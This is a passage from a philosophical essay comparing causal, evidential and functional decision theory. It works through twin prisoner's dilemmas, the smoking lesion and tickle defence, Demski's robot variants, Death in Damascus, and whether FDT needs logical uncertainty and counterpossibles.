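The agent can instead intervene on the shared source code by imagining that it had been different before anyone copied it. Both twins' rules then change, and both twins cooperate. Every arrow in this graph is physical. Schwarz's contingent supposition, "I am the kind of agent who cooperates", amounts to this intervention when the twins come from one original. CDT does not allow it because the agent can no longer affect the code by the time she chooses.

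MacDermott and colleagues stipulate that the agent can find out what the code does only by making her decision. This fits an agent with limited reasoning ability. An agent who knows every logical truth but doesn't know which code is hers is just as unsure of her rule, and both graphs keep all their arrows.

She would find it harder to learn which graph to use. As with Demski's robot, researchers could test the physical graph by forcing one twin's choice, but nobody knows how to test the logical graph this way. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's "epistemic problem". EDT avoids it because researchers can estimate EDT's probabilities by watching many pairs of twins and counting how often their choices match. Knowing every theorem would not solve FDT's problem, because the theorems include what the code returns but not what would be true if it returned something else.

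### Approximate twins

Real people do not have atom-for-atom duplicates. Let *r* be the probability that the two players' acts match, and suppose it is the same whichever act the agent performs. Under EDT, cooperating is worth *r* × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth *r* × $1,000 + (1 − *r*) × $1,001,000. Cooperating is better when *r* is greater than 0.5005, the same threshold as for a predictor's accuracy in Newcomb's problem. Under CDT, defecting is $1,000 better for every value of *r*.

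The condition that *r* be the same for both acts matters. If two strangers each have a 95% chance of defecting, independently of each other, their acts match about 90% of the time. Yet an agent who cooperates has only a 5% chance of meeting a cooperator, so EDT recommends defecting. Fusco quotes Robert Stalnaker making a similar point. When he first encountered Newcomb's problem, he assumed that nearly everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be right about 90% of the time by always predicting two-boxing.

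FDT's advice depends on why the acts match. Suppose nine in ten people from one village cooperate and nine in ten from another defect, purely out of local habit. Two players know that they come from the same village but have forgotten which, and think either equally likely. Their acts match with probability 0.82, whether the agent cooperates or defects. EDT recommends cooperating, which has an expected value of $820,000, compared with $181,000 for defecting. FDT recommends defecting, just as it recommends taking two boxes when a forecast is based on birthplace. But it would recommend cooperating if the 0.82 came from shared reasoning.

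Shared reasoning may be rarer than it looks. Kollin (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, points out that real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory with shortcuts and rough estimates, and that two agents with different amounts of computing power will probably use different approximations. Kollin's graph has arrows from the ideal theory to each approximation, but none between the approximations. An agent who intervenes on her own approximation therefore leaves the other player's act unchanged, and she defects for the same reason a CDT agent does. If she instead conditions on her own output, she learns something about the other player's output, unless something she already knows screens off the correlation. She then cooperates if the two players are similar enough.

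Kollin considers several ways to rescue FDT. One is that the players might happen to use the same approximation, but Kollin thinks this is too unlikely because there are so many possible approximations. How likely it needs to be depends partly on the stakes. If *m* is the probability that the players run the same function, and their acts are otherwise unconnected, then under FDT cooperating is better than defecting by *m* × $1,000,000 − $1,000. FDT therefore recommends cooperating if *m* is above one in a thousand. If defecting added $400,000 instead of $1,000, *m* would have to exceed 40%.

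The players might also follow the ideal theory exactly on problems as simple as this one and approximate it only elsewhere. Kollin replies that they would have to draw the line between simple and difficult problems in exactly the same place, since on this view the function covers every problem on the list and one discrepancy makes it a different function. This seems too strict. Two calculators that disagree about the twentieth decimal place of the square root of 2 can still both be adding when someone asks for 6288 + 1048. A commenter on the post makes a related objection, that people add logical nodes to a causal model because the nodes help predict what happens when they decide, so there is no fixed rule for how finely to divide them. If FDT may divide them more coarsely, it can recommend cooperating with an approximate twin. It then needs a standard for how coarse the division may be,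 which is the gap that MacAskill identified.

The agents in Kollin's argument approximate because they are limited. Logically omniscient agents don't need to, so two that follow FDT and have the same inputs run the same function and cooperate, whereas two that follow CDT defect. If Kollin is right, FDT and CDT give the same advice to many realistic twins and opposite advice to ideal ones, which is the reverse of what the different-agents explanation predicts.

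However, logical omniscience does not guarantee the same inputs. Two perfect logicians may have seen different evidence or stand to win different sums, and each would then be varying her function's output for a situation the other is not in. Kollin suggests that an ideal agent could avoid this problem by choosing a single policy of cooperating whether she is the first player or the second.

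## The smoking lesion

An agent's choice can also correlate with something when no copy of her, forecast or shared reasoning is involved. Brian Skyrms described such a case, the smoking lesion problem, in 1980. In an imaginary world, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get this cancer, and smoking doesn't cause it. An agent who can't tell whether she has the lesion has to decide whether to smoke. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is worth $1,000 to her and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

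| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Refrain | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with smoking in place of two-boxing. CDT recommends smoking because it pays $1,000 more whether or not the agent will get cancer. FDT also recommends smoking, because the lesion doesn't depend on the agent's decision function. Both theories disagree with EDT here, but not with each other, so there is no disagreement between them for logical omniscience to remove.

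If only people with the lesion smoke, EDT values smoking at $11,000 and refraining at $990,000. EDT would recommend refraining even if smoking were much weaker evidence of the lesion. Let *e* be the probability that she has the lesion given that she smokes, minus the probability that she has it given that she refrains. The lesion raises her risk of cancer by 98 percentage points, so under EDT smoking costs *e* × $980,000 and gains $1,000. EDT therefore recommends refraining whenever *e* is above 1/980, even though refraining can't protect her from cancer.

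Gibbard and Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent cannot consistently take one box and smoke, because in both problems a fact she can't affect decides whether she gets the million, and she then chooses whether to take a sure $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a CDT agent would gladly sign an early contract to take one box but would turn down a contract not to smoke. However early the offer came, signing would cost her $1,000 without changing her chance of survival. The two problems are therefore not fully alike, even by CDT's standards.

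### Two sets of preferences

In Yudkowsky and Soares's model, the lesion influences smoking by determining which of two utility functions the agent has. With the lesion, she values smoking at $1,000. Without it, she values smoking at −$1. Her preferences are among the inputs to her decision function, so she could be running either of two decision functions, one for each set of preferences. Her calculation uses her actual preferences, but she cannot observe what they are, so she does not know which function she is running.

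Suppose she has the lesion, and let *p* be the probability she gives to having it. Let *q* be the probability she gives to smoking if she lacks it. FDT has her vary the output of the function that she would run with the lesion, holding fixed both the lesion and the output of the other function:

> Smoking: *p* × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)
>
> Refraining: *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × ($990,000 + *q* × $1,000)

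The $10,000 is the value of a 1% chance of surviving with the lesion, and the $990,000 is the value of a 99% chance of surviving without it. Yudkowsky and Soares leave *q* open but note that its correct value is 0. Someone who would pay a dollar not to smoke has no reason to smoke, so the function for people without the lesion returns "refrain". A logically omniscient agent knows what both functions return, so it must set *q* to 0. The last term then drops out of both lines, and smoking is still better by *p* × $1,000. A limited reasoner who didn't know *q* would get the same answer, since *q* adds the same amount to each line.

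| Probability of the lesion | Smoking under FDT | Refraining under FDT | Advantage of smoking under FDT | Advantage of smoking under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $980,210 | $980,200 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 50% | $500,500 | $500,000 | $500 | $1,000 |
| 99% | $20,790 | $19,800 | $990 | $1,000 |

CDT's margin is larger because CDT sets the act itself, so the agent imagines smoking whether or not she has the lesion. Under FDT she sets the output of a function that moves her body only if she has the lesion. The two theories also agree that a person without the lesion should refrain, since smoking loses her $1 under CDT and (1 − *p*) × $1 under FDT.

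### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT deny that it has to recommend refraining. Schwarz, in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, introduces their reply with an example from the 1950s, when tobacco companies suggested that a genetic disposition caused both the desire to smoke and cancer. The companies assumed that anyone who believed this would keep smoking, but EDT seems to advise such a person to refrain. If smoking adds 1 to her utility, cancer subtracts 10, and she thinks cancer is 80% likely if she smokes and 20% likely if she doesn't, then smoking has an expected utility of −7 and refraining has an expected utility of −2.

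But the gene is supposed to make people smoke by making them want to. Someone who feels a strong desire for a cigarette already has evidence that they carry the gene, and smoking gives them no further evidence. This reply is called the tickle defence. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) traces the name to an imaginary agent who feels a tickle in his left little finger exactly when the predictor has filled the opaque box. He can tell from the tickle whether the box is full, so his choice gives him no further evidence about it. Ellery Eells, who developed the defence in the 1980s, used a "metatickle" instead of a literal tickle, meaning a complete description of the agent's own beliefs and desires.

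Khan sets out the argument in steps. Let A be the agent's smoking, C her having the lesion and T the metatickle. If the lesion can affect her choice only through what she believes and wants, then once those are given, it makes no further difference:

> P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not-C)

An agent who knows her beliefs and desires is certain of T, so she can drop it from both sides, leaving P(A | C) = P(A | not-C). Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so P(C | A) = P(C | not-A). Her smoking is therefore no evidence of the lesion. It is also no evidence of cancer, because only the lesion connected smoking with cancer.

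In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 500 have the lesion. All 500 crave cigarettes, and nobody else does. Of those with the craving, 450 smoke. Of the other 500 people, 50 smoke to fit in with their friends. A smoker picked at random is 90% likely to have the lesion, and a non-smoker is 10% likely to have it, so *e* is 0.8 for anyone who knows nothing about her own cravings. An agent who knows that she has the craving knows that she has the lesion whether or not she smokes, so her craving screens off her act from the disease. EDT then values smoking at $11,000 and refraining at $10,000, and recommends smoking, as CDT and FDT do.

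The argument depends on how the lesion acts. If it changed how people decide instead of what they want, perhaps by making them bad at weighing drawbacks, two people with the same beliefs and desires could choose differently if only one had the lesion. The first equation would then be false. Eells assumed that a rational agent would regard such effects as insignificant compared with the other causes of her rationality, such as her training. Eells and Sober, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, later defended EDT without his earlier assumption that a common cause forms a "conjunctive fork", in which knowing the cause removes the correlation between its effects. An agent who knew her decision procedure as well as her desires would not need Eells's assumption about her training, since the lesion could not affect her choice in a way hidden from her. However, she might then be able to derive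 her own choice, which creates a different problem for EDT.

### Where the correlation comes from

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the smoking lesion only because of its historical importance. They call it "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They accept Eells's complaint that the problem asks agents to choose without knowing their own desires. They also think it is unfair to EDT. If the agent lives among people who follow EDT, and EDT tells them all to refrain, then nobody smokes and smoking can't be a sign of the lesion. The correlation requires that the people around her decide by some other method and that she not know this. Schwarz makes a related complaint, crediting Arif Ahmed and Huw Price with showing that medical cases of this sort would have to be highly unusual.

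The complaint doesn't affect CDT or FDT. In a town where everyone follows either theory, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. The correlation is then perfect, but both theories still recommend smoking.

EDT has no such stable answer among agents who don't know what they want. If nobody smokes, smoking is not bad news, so those who would enjoy it should start, but once they do, it is bad news again. Demski used this instability to repair the case in a blog post, *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. He imagines equal numbers of two types of robot: smoke-lovers, which gain 10 units of utility from smoking, and others, which lose 1. Both types lose 100 if destroyed. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. Each robot has one module that holds its beliefs and another that calculates the value of its options. The belief module can't observe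 the calculation, so the robot acts on preferences it doesn't know it has.

Every robot also has a small chance of acting at random, so there are always a few that smoke. The robots that dislike smoking smoke only by accident. A commenter on Demski's post calculated how often EDT smoke-lovers would smoke. With equal numbers of each type, they smoke about one and a half times as often as the others. At that rate, 60% of smoking robots are smoke-lovers, compared with 50% of all robots. Smoking then appears to raise the risk of destruction by about 10 percentage points. This expected loss of 10 units exactly cancels the pleasure of smoking. If accidents happen 1% of the time, smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5% of the time and almost always give up 10 units without reducing their risk of destruction.

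CDT recommends smoking to every smoke-lover. FDT does too, because the hunter's list doesn't depend on what the robots decide. Under FDT, smoking is better by 5 units, by the same calculation as for the lesion. Demski adds that an updateless version of EDT would do no better, since the robots have no earlier state, in which they knew less, from which to choose a helpful policy. He admits that the robots are badly designed but thinks they are a reasonable model of one way people are ignorant of their own values.

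### Treutlein's objection

Johannes Treutlein replied in a comment that the same kind of ignorance can be used to argue against CDT. In his version, the robots don't mind being destroyed. Smoke-lovers enjoy smoking but later become so ill that they regret it, unless the hunter destroys them first. The others lose 100 by smoking either way, and refraining is worth 0 to everyone.

| | Hunter destroys it | Hunter spares it |
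|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | 10 | −90 |
| Other robot smokes | −100 | −100 |

A smoke-lover that follows CDT gives itself a 50% chance of being on the list. It values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and refrains. A smoke-lover that follows EDT notices that only smoke-lovers would choose to smoke. If it smokes, it is almost certainly on the list, so smoking is worth about 10, and it smokes. Treutlein thinks EDT is right because the smoke-lover will be destroyed.

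Another commenter defended CDT by retelling the story with a magic sword. In a kingdom where people don't know whether they are good or evil, the sword rewards a good person who picks it up but makes an evil one itch for life. If most people are evil, it seems sensible to leave the sword alone. A good person might feel a warm glow at the thought of carrying it and infer that she is good, but that glow is a "tickle", which Demski's robots can't feel.

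Demski wanted a rule that, like CDT, doesn't treat the act as controlling the agent's nature, but that also uses the information the act provides. He suggested updating on each act and then asking how much better it is than the alternative. Treutlein showed that this rule fails in his own case, and Demski agreed. After updating on smoking, smoking is better than refraining by 10, but after updating on refraining, refraining is better than smoking by at least 40, so the rule recommends refraining.

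Neither of them worked out what FDT recommends in Treutlein's case. If we apply the model that Yudkowsky and Soares use for the lesion, FDT disagrees with CDT. The smoke-lover varies a function that controls its body only if it is a smoke-lover. In that case, the hunter will destroy it and smoking gains 10. If it is the other type, a different function controls its body and it refrains. Smoking is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 under FDT, compared with −40 under CDT. No predictor or twin is involved, and the result is the same whether or not the robot can calculate what the other function returns. The theories disagree here because of empirical uncertainty about which preferences the robot has.

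Treutlein's diagnosis suggests that this disagreement is an artefact of the design. The robots calculate the probability of being a type that dislikes smoking, but value that possibility using a smoke-lover's preferences. A consistent robot that didn't know its preferences would value each possibility by the preferences it would have there. Smoking would then be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45. Both types would make the same calculation and refrain, so their acts would reveal nothing about their type, and CDT, FDT and EDT would agree. The three theories would also agree if the robot knew it was a smoke-lover, since it would expect to be destroyed and would smoke.

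### Supposing oneself a smoker

Schwarz replaces FDT's impossible supposition with a contingent one, "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act". The smoking lesion is a hard test for this supposition, though Schwarz does not apply it to the problem. As in the Two-Boxing Gene, something outside the agent's control helps determine what kind of agent she is, so conditioning on the supposition and intervening on it can give different advice.

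Suppose the agent is logically omniscient but doesn't know her preferences. She knows that the function for people with the lesion returns smoking and that the function for people without it returns refraining. If she conditions on being the kind of person who smokes, she must conclude that she has the lesion. Smoking is then worth $11,000 and refraining $990,000, so she refrains, which repeats EDT's original mistake. If she instead intervenes on which kind of person she is, her chance of having the lesion stays at *p*. She imagines that a lesion failed to produce its usual craving, or that a craving appeared without a lesion. Both are logically possible, and smoking is worth $1,000 more than refraining.

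But intervening breaks the agent's match with an identical program that someone else wrote independently. FDT is meant to preserve that match while holding the lesion fixed. When the agent doesn't know her own desires, neither way of making the contingent supposition does both.

Knowing her desires largely solves this problem. If she already knows that she loves smoking, she knows that she has the lesion. Provided that the lesion influences smoking only through desire, she then learns nothing more about her arteries by conditioning on being the kind of smoke-lover who smokes, but she can still learn what an identical program will do. She also avoids an ambiguity in the word "kind". If she doesn't know her desires, supposing that she smokes may mean supposing that she has different tastes, and it is unclear why the pleasures of someone with different tastes should guide her choice.

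In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz groups FDT with theories on which an agent chooses an act according to whether agents who do well are disposed to choose it. In the lesion problem, most people who do well are disposed to refrain from smoking, because they don't have the lesion, yet FDT recommends smoking. So the description fits FDT only if "do well" means doing well because of the disposition, or because of something that depends on the same decision function.

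### What knowing one's desires changes

Demski's post suggests that CDT and EDT would agree for ideal agents, who could condition on every input to their decisions. An agent who follows EDT but can't observe some of those inputs mistakes a sign of them for a reason to act. CDT corrects this mistake by cutting connections that the inputs would have screened off. This idea fits the dispute between CDT and EDT much better than the different-agents explanation fits the one between CDT and FDT. Demski offers the idea only as plausible, however, and Treutlein's example casts doubt on whether CDT always makes the right correction.

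On this account, the agent's knowledge of herself matters, rather than her knowledge of logic. One commenter tried to separate CDT from EDT using an agent with too little computing power. The agent can attempt a mission that she thinks has a 50% chance of success, or first pay for a calculation that will change that probability to 1% or 99%. The commenter argued that under EDT she might skip the calculation, because agents who attempt the mission have usually calculated that they will succeed. Demski answered that the agent would also condition on knowing that she hasn't done the calculation. The commenter then concluded that the example rested on a confusion.

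Self-knowledge doesn't always make EDT agree with CDT. Eells said little about how an agent comes to know her final beliefs and desires. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, models this as a process of deliberation that gradually breaks the correlation between her act and the state of the world. Khan shows that the method works for Newcomb's problem but runs into trouble with Death in Damascus. In that problem, Death has predicted which of two cities a woman will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. Survival is worth 10 to her, and fleeing to Aleppo lowers her utility by 1. Under simple EDT she should stay in Damascus to avoid that loss, while under CDT each city looks worse as soon as she leans towards it. Under some versions of CDT, she settles on fleeing with a probability of 0.474. An EDT agent who follows Huttegger's process reaches that answer only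 with further assumptions about how the metatickle works, which Khan finds questionable.

In Newcomb's problem, the same reasoning leads Eells's EDT agent to take both boxes, as a CDT agent does. But knowing exactly what she wants doesn't remove any arrow from an FDT agent's graph, so if the predictor modelled her reasoning, FDT still recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both.

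## An agent who can work out her own choice

A self-knowing omniscient agent knows her desires, the program she runs and its inputs, so she can derive her act before she performs it. Every other act is then inconsistent with what she knows, yet both theories require her to compare acts. If she could make that comparison using CDT but not FDT, she would be an ideal reasoner whom only CDT can advise, which would support the different-agents explanation.

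### One dollar or a hundred

The difficulty arises even without a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who can take a $1 bill or a $100 bill but not both. Nothing else depends on her choice, so any sensible theory should recommend the $100.

EDT may not. Suppose the agent is certain that she will take the $1. To evaluate taking the $100, she has to work out how probable each outcome is given that act:

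> P(outcome | ACT = $100) = P(outcome and ACT = $100) ÷ P(ACT = $100) = 0 ÷ 0

Suppose an agent choosing between $1 and $100 is certain she will take the $1. The expected utility of taking the $100 is then undefined, because it is conditional on an act with probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT leaves out such acts, so she takes the $1, the only option left, and her certainty turns out to be correct. If she had been certain of taking the $100, she would have taken that instead and been right again. Wolfgang Spohn noted in 1977 that such an agent can end up doing anything, given extreme enough beliefs about her own act.

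Knowing every theorem doesn't help her, because her beliefs are among the inputs to her program. The program returns "$1" if she is certain she will take the $1, and "$100" if she is certain she will take the $100. In either case, she can check the calculation and find no error.

CDT avoids the division because it sets the act by intervention and reads the payoff from an equation that covers both bills, including the one the agent is sure not to take. FDT sets the output of the agent's function and follows one arrow to her act and another to the payoff. Someone has to supply that graph, but nobody would dispute it in a case this simple.

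| Theory | Value of taking $1 | Value of taking $100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, certain of the $1 | $1 | Undefined | $1 |
| EDT, certain of the $100 | Undefined | $100 | $100 |
| CDT | $1 | $100 | $100 |
| FDT | $1 | $100 | $100 |

A defender of EDT could say that nobody is ever certain of her act, since a cosmic ray might strike her brain and make her reach for the other bill. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a variant in which there is a tiny chance of this happening, and anyone affected has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Both acts now have a defined value. But an EDT agent who is sure that she will choose the $1 unless a ray strikes can end up with the $100 only if one does. Taking the $100 is therefore worth $100 − $1,000 = −$900 to her, and she takes the $1. She will take the $100 only if she thinks she might choose it deliberately, and thinks this at least about nine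 times as likely as a ray. CDT and FDT agents take the $100 whatever they expect to do, because supposing that they take it, in either theory's sense, doesn't make a ray more likely.

Certainty about her own choice can also lead an EDT agent to choose well. In a case called XOR blackmail, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. Paying has no effect on whether there are termites. But once she has the letter, paying is proof that there are none, so EDT compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and recommends paying. The tickle defence doesn't help, because she pays even with perfect knowledge of her own desires. She refuses only if she is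 already certain that she will refuse and so cannot consider paying. Yudkowsky and Soares, citing James Joyce, object that a theory deserves no credit for a good choice if somebody else had to give the agent the belief that she would make it.

### Newcomb's problem after the agent has derived her act

CDT and FDT agree about the two bills, but they still disagree about Newcomb's problem after the agent has worked out what she will do.

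Yudkowsky and Soares consider an FDT agent who can follow her own reasoning. She is almost certain that she one-boxes, and therefore about 99% sure that box B is full. They argue that this gives her no reason to take the extra $1,000 as well. When she supposes that she takes both boxes, she has to suppose that FDT returns "two-box" on her inputs, and a predictor who is good at reasoning about FDT would then have left box B empty. They compare her to someone who supposes that Fermat's last theorem is false and so expects elliptic curves to have different properties.

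Their agent is only almost certain, but complete certainty would not change her calculation, because an intervention replaces a variable's old value without dividing by its probability. The table below assumes the usual predictor with 99% accuracy.

| Agent | Act she has derived | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| FDT | One box | $990,000 | $11,000 |
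| EDT, certain of one-boxing | One box | $990,000 | Undefined |
| EDT, certain of two-boxing | Two boxes | Undefined | $11,000 |

The CDT agent knows that she two-boxes, so she thinks box B is only 1% likely to be full, and she uses that probability to evaluate both one-boxing and two-boxing.

Her $10,000 is as hypothetical as the FDT agent's $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point with a perfect predictor. They imagine asking a CDT agent, as she leaves with her $1,000, what would have happened if she had taken one box. She answers that she would have left with nothing, which would require the infallible predictor to have made a mistake. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336, and they call CDT's interventions "impossible". Their criticism is partly right, because a mistaken forecast contradicts the description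 of the problem. But it doesn't contradict a theorem, as the FDT agent's supposition does.

Self-knowledge can also leave CDT without stable advice, as in Death in Damascus, where a city looks worse the more the agent expects to choose it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) uses a version in which survival is worth $1,000, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1 and Death has predicted the agent perfectly. If she is certain that she will stay, CDT values staying at $0 and fleeing at $999, so it recommends fleeing. If she is certain that she will flee, CDT values staying at $1,000 and fleeing at −$1, so it recommends staying.

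Soares and Levinstein describe Joyce's response, in which the agent revises her beliefs until neither act looks better. Let *s* be her probability of staying. The values of staying and fleeing are equal when 1,000 × (1 − *s*) = 1,000 × *s* − 1, which gives *s* = 0.5005. She can then decide by a mental coin toss with that bias. But the coin is only pseudo-random, so a self-knowing omniscient agent knows how it will land, and the problem returns. No such agent can follow CDT here and be right about what she will do. FDT can still advise her, because an FDT agent values staying at $0 and fleeing at −$1, so she stays, and learning that she will stay gives her no reason to change her mind.

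### Conditioning on one's own act

If FDT can advise an agent who is certain of every logical truth, it is unclear why its supporters talk about logical uncertainty so much. Chris Leong raised this question about updateless decision theory (UDT), Wei Dai's proposal, which Soares and Levinstein say FDT generalises. In a comment on *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)*, a 2019 post by the blogger riceissa, Leong pointed out that most of the common problems, including Newcomb's, don't seem to require logical uncertainty.

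Dai answered that UDT needs logical uncertainty to define what conditioning on an act means. An agent who conditions on "I take one box" has to say what "I" refers to. Dai thinks treating "I" as a basic term runs into all kinds of problems, so he replaces the sentence with "source code X returns one-boxing", where X is the agent's own program. Logic alone determines whether X returns one-boxing, so she can condition on either answer only if she is logically uncertain.

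Leong still did not see why working out the consequences of a program's output requires logical uncertainty. Rob Bensinger replied that the agent has to compare several outputs, although a close enough look at her program would rule out all but one. Leong then wondered whether consistent suppositions would be enough for this comparison, an idea close to Schwarz's contingent supposition.

The exchange shows that "FDT" covers two procedures. Yudkowsky and Soares would ideally use an operator, written "true", that revises the agent's probabilities to fit any logical sentence. With it she could work out, for instance, how probable the Riemann hypothesis is on the supposition that the twin prime conjecture is false. They don't know how to define this operator, so in their published formula the agent intervenes on a graph she is given. They say in a footnote that some functional decision theorists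 hope to condition on logical sentences instead, but that nobody has defined conditional probabilities for sentences that are logically false.

| Agent | Intervening on a supplied graph | Conditioning on what her code returns |
|---|---|---|
| Limited, has not worked out her act | Verdict | Verdict |
| Limited, has worked out her act | Verdict | No verdict |
| Omniscient, self-ignorant | Verdict | No verdict |
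| Omniscient, self-knowing | Verdict | No verdict |

The self-ignorant agent may not know whether she runs Solo or Duo, but she is certain that Solo returns one-boxing and Duo returns two-boxing. "Solo returns two-boxing" therefore has probability zero for her, whichever program she runs, so she cannot condition on it. She could condition on "I run Duo", which she is unsure of, but that brings back the "I" that Dai wanted to replace.

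The different-agents explanation is right that one version of FDT can only advise agents who still have something to work out. But it misplaces the boundary between the agents this version can advise and those it can't, because a person of ordinary ability can work out that she will take $100 over $1, and the method then fails for her too. EDT has the same problem. Christiano (2018), in *EDT vs CDT 2*, calls the need to condition on the impossible an important argument for CDT, which he had left out of his earlier case for EDT.

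### Whether every counterpossible is true

The version of FDT that intervenes on a graph gives the omniscient agent a number, but a critic can object that the number is meaningless. On the theories of counterfactuals that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the possible worlds most like ours where A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds. Lewis then counts the conditional as true, just as "every unicorn in this room is asleep" is true when the room has no unicorns. Stalnaker gets the same result by adding an absurd world in which everything is true.

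Suppose an FDT agent facing a perfect predictor has derived that she takes one box. Her function cannot return "two-box", so on these theories all four of these conditionals are true: if it did, she would get nothing; if it did, she would get $1,000; if it did, she would get $1,000,000; and if it did, she would get $1,001,000. If she gave each probability 1, two-boxing would be worth the sum of the four payoffs, $2,002,000, which is twice the most the boxes can hold. She would prefer it to the $1,000,000 from one-boxing and so contradict her own derivation. The standard semantics therefore makes an FDT agent's calculation useless rather than turning her into a CDT agent.

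Some philosophers reject the standard result for reasons unrelated to decision theory. Daniel Nolan uses the example of Thomas Hobbes, who tried to do something impossible, squaring the circle. It seems true that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and false that they would have. To allow for this, Nolan and others add impossible worlds to the possible ones and ask which are most like ours. Timothy Williamson defends the standard result and attributes such judgements to a rule of thumb that usually works but misleads us about impossibilities.

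Even if some counterpossibles are false, FDT still needs particular ones to be true. In one impossible world, the agent's function returns two-boxing both in her head and in the predictor's computer. In another, it returns two-boxing in her head but still returns one-boxing in the computer, so the predictor fills the box. A defender of FDT has to explain why the first world is more like ours, even though the second keeps the actual forecast and the actual million. MacAskill's worry is more general. He expects that if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336, the laws of nature would be radically different too, because they rely on mathematics. The agent would learn little about her boxes by imagining such a world.

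Yudkowsky and Soares reply first that an FDT agent doesn't need a complete theory of impossibility. She only needs to answer questions such as how this predictor's forecast would change if her algorithm returned something else, and they say people seem to handle such questions fairly well. They also reply that her hypotheticals are only tools for calculation, like notes on scratch paper. This avoids the dispute about what English conditionals mean, but it doesn't explain which hypotheticals she should use. A CDT agent can also treat hypotheticals as tools for calculation, and in hers the contents of the box stay the same whatever she chooses.

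Demski takes the objection more seriously. In his comments on MacAskill's critique, he says the problem of defining these counterfactuals would seem damning if some other approach could avoid it, but he doubts that any can. EDT must deal with agents who know their own acts. He withdrew his argument that CDT faces the problem too, but Yudkowsky and Soares give another argument that it does. In a deterministic world, a CDT agent can perform only one act, just as an FDT agent's function can return only one output. They conclude that any principled objection to controlling a function's output would also rule out controlling one's own act.

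That argument answers the objection that an agent shouldn't suppose what she knows to be false, since both theories require this, but it doesn't answer the objection that she shouldn't suppose a contradiction. A CDT agent can avoid contradiction by supposing a fault in her brain, while an FDT agent has no contingent belief to give up.

A causal decision theorist who refuses to imagine faults loses this advantage. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment proposes that an agent use EDT's method when she assumes that facts her decision does not affect determine her act. If she knows that those facts determine that she will take the $100, she seems to have no way to evaluate taking the $1, which is the same problem EDT had.

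### Where the dependency graph comes from

An account of counterpossibles would explain what the arrows in FDT's graph mean, but the agent would still have to find out where to draw them. Pearl's methods infer causal arrows partly from which things vary together and which correlations disappear once a third thing is known. A limited reasoner can begin to do something similar with logic. Before she has worked out 6288 + 1048, seeing 7336 on the calculator in Paris makes her more confident that the one in Tokyo shows 7336. Once she has done the sum herself, she learns hardly anything more about the display in Tokyo from the one in Paris, so the sum screens off one display from the other, as a common cause would.

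An omniscient agent has already done every sum. If A is any logical truth, its probability is 1, and for any other claim B:

> P(A and B) = P(B) = P(A) × P(B)

An agent who knows every logical truth gives each one probability 1, which makes it probabilistically independent of everything else. Suppose her function returns "one-box". One predictor runs that function, and another runs a single line of code that returns "one-box" for everybody. Under her probabilities, her function's output is uncorrelated with both forecasts, so she can't use those probabilities to work out that only the first forecast depends on it.

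The best argument for tying FDT to logical uncertainty is that the most obvious way of discovering a graph requires it, even though intervening on the graph doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares are not sure that anyone can construct such a graph satisfactorily within Pearl's framework.

The omniscient agent has other information, but none of it is quite enough. She can read the predictors' programs and will find her function in only one of them. But a programmer can write the same function in many ways, so she needs a rule for recognising it. She can't treat two programs as the same whenever they provably return the same answer to this problem, because the single line of code would then count as her function too. Comparing the programs on other problems would distinguish the single line of code from her function, but it would not tell her what would be different if her function returned something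 else on this problem.

She could even use the uncertainty of a program that knows less than she does. She knows what every program outputs, including programs that assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. So she knows how strongly such a program would connect her function's output with the forecast before it had worked out either. But different programs might connect them differently, and no theorem determines which one she should trust.

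Limited reasoners are not much better off. Garrabrant and colleagues' market-like probabilities allow for uncertainty about logic. But according to Demski, they have so far produced only conditional probabilities closer in spirit to EDT, which match FDT in some problems but not others. Logical uncertainty may be necessary for finding the graph, but nobody has shown that it is enough.

### Whether a deliberator can predict herself

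Isaac Levi would object to the description of the agent rather than to either theory. He held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so someone deciding between acts has no probabilities for performing them. Spohn likewise argued that a model of a decision should not contain such probabilities. One reason is that bets, the traditional way to measure probabilities, can't measure these. If someone offers the agent a bet that pays $1,000 if she takes the $1 bill, she will take the bill to win the bet, so you can't tell from her willingness to bet what she expected before the offer.

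On this view, an agent's certainty that she will choose $1 is never the reason she chooses it. The view also implies that a self-knowing omniscient agent cannot deliberate. Her program, its inputs and the theorems together imply her act, so she can avoid being certain of it only by giving up some of her knowledge. Joyce's view, as Soares and Levinstein describe it, is milder. His agent has probabilities for her own acts, but she must avoid being certain of them in a case like Death in Damascus.

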